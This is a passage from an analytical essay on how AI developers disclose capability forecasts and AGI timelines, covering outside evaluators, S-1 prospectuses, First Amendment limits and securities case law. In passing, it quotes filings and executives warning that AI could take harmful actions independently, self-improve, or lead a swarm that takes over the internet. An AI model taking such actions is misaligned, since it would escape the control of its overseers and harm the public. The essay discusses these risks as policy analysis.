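Both companies have since given outsiders more access. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, though OpenAI can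 redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redactions | Narrow ones | Confidential information |

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's position at Anthropic. The law gives examiners access that a bank can't end, whereas METR has access only by agreement. Access by itself also doesn't give an assessor the job of checking a claimed milestone. At OpenAI, the agreed scope determines whether anyone checks the next claim about an automated researcher, so the company should say now whether that scope includes its March 2028 target. Anthropic could ask METR to examine its claim that Claude leads 26% of the company's research and development. In both cases,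 the company should give the assessor its definition before announcing the result.

### Trade secrets and distorted measurements

Companies will object that such reports would expose trade secrets. This is a real concern for the tasks but much less of one for success rates. The state laws already have a workable compromise. Companies may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Illinois also lets a company require its auditors to read documents on the company's premises without taking notes.

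Measurements can also change the behaviour they are meant to describe. If Congress imposed stricter rules once AI carried out half of a company's research, the company would have a reason to call a project "human-led" because an employee had approved the plan. If investors rewarded a high AI share, the company would have a reason to count every routine script as AI research. A company that was raising money while facing regulation would have both incentives, and they wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

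To limit manipulation of test results, a law could require several measurements that are hard to distort at the same time, such as success rates, the number of human interventions and the computing power used. Assessors could keep some of the test tasks secret and replace them regularly. If a company refused to test a model, regulators could treat the model as having passed the threshold.

### The First Amendment

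The US Constitution limits the government's power both to silence companies and to make them speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in advertising, provided the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are much more sceptical of laws that make a company express an opinion.

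X, Elon Musk's social network, won a case of this kind in 2024. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that this part of the law probably violated the First Amendment, because it would have forced companies to give their views on contested subjects. Musk's AI company, xAI, could make the same argument against a law that required it to publish AGI forecasts.

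A company's record of what its agents did last quarter resembles the factual disclosures in *Zauderer*, although its lawyers could argue that the government's definition of "research" was controversial. Requiring a date for AGI would be much harder to defend, because the date is an opinion about the future, it depends on a disputed definition, and the executive may honestly have no view. A law that required every developer to publish one would probably face strict review. A confidential report to a regulator might be easier to defend, but in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names secret.

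Legislators would have a stronger case for demanding forecasts that already exist. A subpoena for the estimates in a company's board papers doesn't make anyone form an opinion. Executives might respond by no longer putting estimates in writing. But a developer that spends tens of billions of dollars on data centres has to make some assumption about what its models will be able to do when the buildings open, and its directors and lenders will want to see that assumption.

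## What securities law requires companies to tell investors

US securities law requires a company to describe its business, finances and risks in a public document, the S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. This partly makes up for small investors' lack of bargaining power. Someone buying ten shares can't insist on seeing what a developer expects from AI, as a lender can before financing a data centre. The law doesn't require a date for AGI, but a company that misleads investors about one may have to compensate them.

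### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, the leading AI developers either belonged to much larger listed companies, as Google DeepMind does, or raised money privately. SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, published its S-1 in May and listed in June. Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June and published its S-1 on 26 October. It listed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

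OpenAI submitted its confidential draft a week after Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* reports that OpenAI said at the time that some of what it wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company". In September, Sam Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety. The company now aims for the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). Its draft is still secret, so outsiders can't compare it with Altman's prediction that OpenAI will have a system he considers AGI before the end of this year.

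### What the filings contain about powerful AI

Anthropic told investors to expect "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, a Straits Times article about a draft of the prospectus, adds that such systems would control laboratory equipment and robots and run for weeks with little or no human intervention. This is a higher bar than in Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House, where the standard was the level of a Nobel Prize winner in *most* disciplines. The submission also gave a date, but the newspaper's account of the draft doesn't mention one.

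Other passages differ from public statements in the same way:

| Subject | Anthropic's filings | What its staff have said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | May "soon" reach its own threshold for AI-driven progress | AI able to design its successors by the end of 2028 (Clark) |
| Loss of control | AI could "take harmful actions independently and at scale" | AI able to lead a swarm that takes over the internet, within six to 12 months (Amodei) |
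| Human extinction | AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Chance above 10% within a decade (Hubinger) |

The quoted passages from the filings contain no year or probability. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, gave his figure in September. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* presents Amodei's warning alongside the filing's. "Powerful AI" in the prospectus would earn one point out of five under the scoring used for executives' statements, for naming a capability.

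Self-improvement matters most to shareholders because Anthropic's plans depend on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, read the S-1 closely and concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic also warns that models built this way could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

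Anthropic went further in an amended filing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The company acknowledged that it has not always noticed at once when its development sped up. No current model has been found to exceed the self-improvement threshold, though Anthropic is still evaluating the data. It doesn't currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight. To keep people in control, it may revise its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its public rules for managing dangerous capabilities. A shareholder would want to know how much of AI development the business plan needs AI to automate, and by what year, but "soon" doesn't specify either.

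SpaceX's filing gives a very large estimate of the market the company says it could address, but the estimate measures money, not AI capability. AI makes up 93% of that market, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) cautions investors not to give such estimates "undue weight". The company also takes no responsibility for information that others may give investors outside the prospectus. At Davos that January, Musk had predicted AGI "by year-end". As SpaceX's chief executive, he isn't an outsider to the company, and the disclaimer wouldn't by itself protect him from a lawsuit over what he said.

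### What counts as material

Investors can sue over a false statement only if it was material. The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), when an event may never happen, courts weigh both how likely it is and how much it would matter.

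Suppose investors think that AGI by 2030 would add $2 trillion to a company now worth $1.75 trillion. If the company's researchers privately lower their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 from 30% to 10%, the expected gain falls from $600 billion to $200 billion. That $400 billion drop is nearly a quarter of the company's current value. Judges would have trouble calling such a revision trivial, though they don't calculate materiality this way.

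Talk about the pace of AI has already moved share prices. Hindustan Times reports that the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $600 billion on 14 and 15 September, after Amodei called for a slowdown, because traders feared that slower development would mean less spending on chips. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business.

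Two rules cover most false statements. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material errors in its registration statement, even honest ones. Rule 10b-5 covers what a company says anywhere, including on podcasts and to private investors, but the person suing has to prove that the speaker meant to deceive or was reckless. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a company isn't liable under Rule 10b-5 for leaving something out unless the omission makes another statement misleading. An executive who never mentions AGI therefore faces little risk of liability under the rule.

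### Opinions in a registration statement

"We expect AGI by 2028" is an opinion, and the leading case on opinions in registration statements is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and investors argued that the statement was false.

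The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong. Investors can still win if they show that the company didn't hold the opinion, that the opinion rested on a stated fact that was untrue, or that the company left out facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. A company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer may mislead readers even if it sincerely believes this. But it needn't report every doubt, such as one junior lawyer's dissent. The court added that investors don't expect a registration statement to contain "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments" of the kind people make in daily life.

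Some forecasts are nearly impossible to challenge under this test. When Altman says OpenAI will have a system that he considers AGI, he is predicting his own opinion, so an investor would have to prove that he didn't expect to hold that opinion.

Lower courts also apply *Omnicare* to statements outside registration statements. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors held rights that would pay out if US regulators approved a drug by March 2014. Sanofi had been optimistic in public but hadn't disclosed that officials had repeatedly criticised the design of its trials. The regulator rejected the drug, then approved it after the deadline. The investors sued and lost, because the court found that Sanofi had sincerely believed in the drug and hadn't promised that all the evidence was favourable. An AI company that announced a date for AGI without disclosing some discouraging test results could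 make the same argument.

### Forecasts with warnings attached

Congress gave forecasts extra protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Its "safe harbour" shields a company from private lawsuits over a forward-looking statement if either the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or the investors can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false.

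Congress excluded statements made in connection with an initial public offering from the safe harbour, because buyers know least about the company then. The safe harbour also covers only companies that already file regular public reports. Anthropic therefore had no such protection for its S-1, and OpenAI has none when it pitches to private investors today. Anthropic and SpaceX can now use the safe harbour for most of their new forecasts. For example, Musk predicted in November that Grok 5 would pass Claude Opus 5.5 within about three months. If it doesn't, SpaceX shareholders who sue will generally have to show both that he knew it wouldn't and that the prediction came without adequate warnings. The safe harbour doesn't apply to enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

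A company not covered by the safe harbour can rely on the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which protects forecasts accompanied by specific warnings. The best-known case concerns Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. Its prospectus expressed the belief that the casino would earn enough to repay its bonds, but also warned that it had no operating history and faced intense competition. After the business failed to pay, a federal appeals court held in 1993 that these warnings were detailed enough to defeat the bondholders' claim, though a general reminder that investments are risky would not have been.

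This doctrine helps explain why Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks. The company may also be more worried than others, since SpaceX devoted only about 38 pages to them. In either case, including a warning creates little legal risk for the company, but omitting one could expose it to substantial liability.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. Facebook told investors that others "could" misuse its users' data after it had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had done so. An appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2023, and the Supreme Court left the decision in place a year later. Anthropic's lawyers would have had reason to consider that case when the company warned that it might "soon" reach its threshold, because "soon" would have been a half-truth if a model had already passed the threshold. Anthropic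 added that no model was known to have passed but that evaluation was continuing. This was a statement about the present, which someone with access to the records could check.

### Puffery

Courts also dismiss claims over puffery, which means statements so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on them. "Superintelligence is in sight" is probably puffery. In *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, Saini and Wang quote Anthropic's belief, stated in its prospectus, that AI "will rapidly transform every sector of the global economy". That may also be puffery, since "rapidly" could mean three years or thirty.

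Promises can be puffery as well. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He didn't say what evidence would give the company that confidence, so a shareholder who thought Anthropic had released a model too early would have to prove that the company wasn't confident the model was safe.

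### One forecast, three levels of exposure

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company says one of three things, either in its IPO prospectus or on a call with investors a year later, when he also gives specific warnings.

| Statement | Legal risk in the prospectus | Legal risk on the later call |
|---|---|---|
| "AGI is close" | Low, probably puffery | Low, probably puffery |
| "We expect AGI by 2028", and internal forecasts agree | Fairly low if he is sincere and has a sound basis | Very low, because of the safe harbour |
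| "We expect AGI by 2028", while internal forecasts say 2033 | High | Uncertain, and dependent on the court |

Saying "AGI is close" is nearly safe in both places, even if the company's researchers don't expect it until 2033, because seven years may count as close. In the second case, the company isn't liable merely because 2028 passes without AGI. Its lawyers would still worry, since shareholders might claim that the forecast lacked a proper basis, and defending against that claim could take years.

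In the third case, much depends on who forecast 2033. If the chief executive shared that view, he stated an opinion he didn't hold, and investors have a strong case under *Omnicare*. If he sincerely disagreed with his researchers, investors could still argue that he misled them by hiding the disagreement. One engineer's dissenting memo probably wouldn't be enough to support that argument, but a forecast that the board had used to approve the budget probably would be.

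He might escape liability for the forecast on the later call even if he knew it was false. The federal appeals court that covers California has held that when a company gives meaningful warnings, the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant. The appeals court that covers Texas, where SpaceX is based, has been less forgiving. Some courts also refuse to treat a warning as meaningful if it conceals what the company already knows, so "our forecasts may prove wrong" might not protect an executive whose own forecast already contradicted what he told investors.

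Because "AGI" is undefined, the company can also argue that its public date referred to AI that matches a median adult on most cognitive tasks, while its internal date referred to AI that rivals Einstein. Investors would need documents showing that both dates used the same definition, but under the 1995 act they usually can't demand documents until a judge has decided that their complaint is strong enough to proceed. Until then, they would have to rely on leaks, former employees or published records.

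The executive's fourth option is to say, "We give AGI, as defined on page 12, a 40% chance by the end of 2028. Our researchers' median date is 2033, and I am more optimistic than they are because our last two models beat their forecasts." This is the most informative of the four statements, and it is fairly safe if the reasons are given honestly. But a cautious lawyer would compare it with saying "AGI is close" or saying nothing, and it is riskier than the first and much riskier than the second. The law therefore encourages companies to be specific about dangers and vague about dates, even though it would seldom punish an honest forecast.

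### Tesla's dates

The closest precedents for AGI dates come from Tesla, another company that Musk runs. In May 2017 Tesla said it was on track to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. It reached that rate about six months late. Investors alleged that employees had warned Musk that the goal was out of reach, but in *Wochos v. Tesla* (2021) a federal appeals court ruled for Tesla. The court held that the target was a forward-looking statement, and that "on track" added little because anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable. A court would probably treat OpenAI's claim of "strong progress" towards an automated researcher by March 2028 the same way.

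In April 2019 Musk said he felt "very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year". Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. His prediction allowed at most 20 months, and even this limited version took 74, a delay ratio of 3.7. Shareholders sued in 2023 over several years of such claims about self-driving. A federal judge in California dismissed the complaint in September 2024, largely because the predicted dates were forward-looking statements and because the shareholders hadn't adequately shown that Tesla's claims about its existing software were false.

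Lawyers have adapted by challenging what an announced date implies about the product's current state. When Apple delayed its improved version of the Siri assistant, a shareholder sued in June 2025, alleging that the company had no working prototype when it presented the features a year earlier. If he is right, Apple misdescribed the features when it announced them. The same approach could work against an AI company that announced a date for an automated researcher before running any end-to-end tests.

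### AI claims the SEC has pursued

The SEC has brought several cases over exaggerated claims about AI, which it calls "AI washing". They concern what a product could already do:

| Company | Claim | What the SEC found or alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | Used clients' data in its AI models | It didn't | $225,000 fine, 2024 |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 fine, 2024 |
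| Presto, a restaurant technology company | Its AI removed the need for people to take orders | Most orders needed human help | Order without a fine, 2025 |
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completed customers' purchases | Contract workers completed them | Founder charged, 2025 |

Presto's case is the most relevant to the AI laboratories because it depended on how often people had to step in. OpenAI published such figures for its research agents alongside its claim to have built an automated research intern, which makes the claim harder to call deceptive. If OpenAI had claimed full autonomy and kept those figures secret, its position would have been much like Presto's.

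Nate never listed on a stock exchange. Its founder had raised more than $40 million from private investors, so his case also shows that these rules apply to OpenAI even before its share sale. But in all four cases, investigators could compare the claim with an existing product. They can't check a prediction of AGI in 2029 that way, so they would need evidence of what the company believed when it announced the date.

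### The quiet before a share sale

US law also limits publicity before an offering, to keep companies from promoting their shares before buyers can read the prospectus. A company can't offer shares to the general public until it publicly files its S-1, and the SEC counts an interview as an offer if it seems designed to stir up interest. Rule 135 lets the company announce the bare fact of a planned sale. Anthropic (2026) did so on 1 June in a notice of a few sentences, saying it had not yet set the number of shares or the price.

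Under another rule, a company preparing its first offering may keep publishing the factual business information it normally gives customers. The rule doesn't cover forecasts, so "Our model completed 35% of these tasks" is easier to clear with a lawyer than "our model will complete 90% of them by 2028". A company that breaks the limits may have to delay its offering or give buyers their money back. In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's share sale, and Google responded by adding the whole interview to its registration statement.

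AI executives have kept speaking publicly despite the limits. Anthropic published a warning about self-improving AI three days after its confidential filing, the Miami Herald reports, and Amodei gave his six-to-12-month warning in September, while the SEC was still reviewing the draft. Such warnings don't look much like sales pitches, although Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data provider PitchBook, suspected that the calls for caution were meant to win over investors. Securities law also exempts statements made more than 30 days before the public filing, as long as they don't mention the offering. Altman could have relied on this exemption when he predicted AGI in August. It will no longer cover his statements from about a month before OpenAI publishes its S-1, so reporters who want an AGI date from him should ask this winter.

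### What investors can find out

Private investors can get forecasts that companies don't publish. OpenAI has told investors in its current funding round to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times its forecast for 2026, according to Exame. Private investors can also refuse to invest until they see a forecast of capabilities, or write a definition of AGI into the contract. The public mostly learns of these figures from leaks. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue in November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook. If a company also forecast what its agents will be able to do, it could presumably report how far it missed that forecast, as it can with revenue.

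Before a share sale, a company may also meet privately with large institutions to test their interest. Once the company is listed, Regulation FD generally forbids it to give material information to selected investors without also telling the public. If Anthropic were listed and its finance chief told a pension fund in January 2027 that powerful AI would arrive in 2029, the company would have to publish the forecast, provided it was material news.

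Shareholders can sometimes inspect a company's internal records. Anthropic is a Delaware company, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and Delaware law lets shareholders see board minutes and the papers given to directors if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. They need some evidence of wrongdoing first, and curiosity about AGI isn't enough. The company can also insist that they keep the records confidential. But if Anthropic's directors have seen a written forecast for powerful AI, an inspection request is one of the few legal ways an ordinary investor might read it.

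Shareholders won't achieve much by voting. Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic's founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each. At either company, a proposal for a yearly forecast could lose even if every other shareholder voted for it.

A company that goes ahead with its offering must publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) is one of these drafts. A journalist could compare successive versions to see whether a company's lawyers had removed a date for AGI or replaced "will" with "could".

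The SEC also publishes the letters containing its staff's questions and the company's answers, no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends. SOC Investment Group, which questioned what SpaceX had left out about xAI, said it was waiting for those letters, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Anthropic's letters could appear from mid-December and may show whether SEC staff asked what "soon" meant.

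### What the law leaves unprotected

The SEC doesn't vouch for a prospectus. The cover page of SpaceX's prospectus states, as the law requires, that the commission has not passed judgment on the document's "adequacy or accuracy". SEC staff can ask for clearer disclosure, but they don't test whether an AI model is close to improving itself.

Section 11 also limits compensation. If a company sold shares at $83 with a misleading prospectus, and they were worth $60 when investors sued, the investors could recover at most $23 a share. Someone who had paid $111.50 on the first day would get no more than that, because the calculation starts from the offering price. If the company proved that a general fall in the market had caused $15 of the loss, the most they could recover would fall to $8 a share. Buyers must also show that their shares came from that offering, which becomes difficult once other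 shares are on the market.

Time limits are a bigger problem for long forecasts. Investors have at most three years after the offering to sue under section 11, and five years after the statement to sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5. If a prospectus from November 2026 had promised AGI by the end of 2030, the section 11 deadline would pass more than a year before anyone could say the promise had failed. To sue under section 11, shareholders would have to discover before that deadline that the company hadn't believed its forecast.

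An employee could alert investors or the SEC if a company's internal AGI timeline differs from the one it has given them. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and federal law protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to it. The whistleblower protections in the state AI laws don't cover the finance manager who saw a 2035 date for AGI in a budget, but federal law might protect him if his company was telling investors to expect AGI in 2029.

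Securities law protects people who trade in shares, and only against certain financial losses. If a company privately expected AGI in 2028 but publicly predicted 2040, shareholders who relied on the public forecast and sold too cheaply might have a claim. A minister who relied on it and put off preparing would not, and neither would an accountant who spent those years retraining for a job that AI was about to take over.
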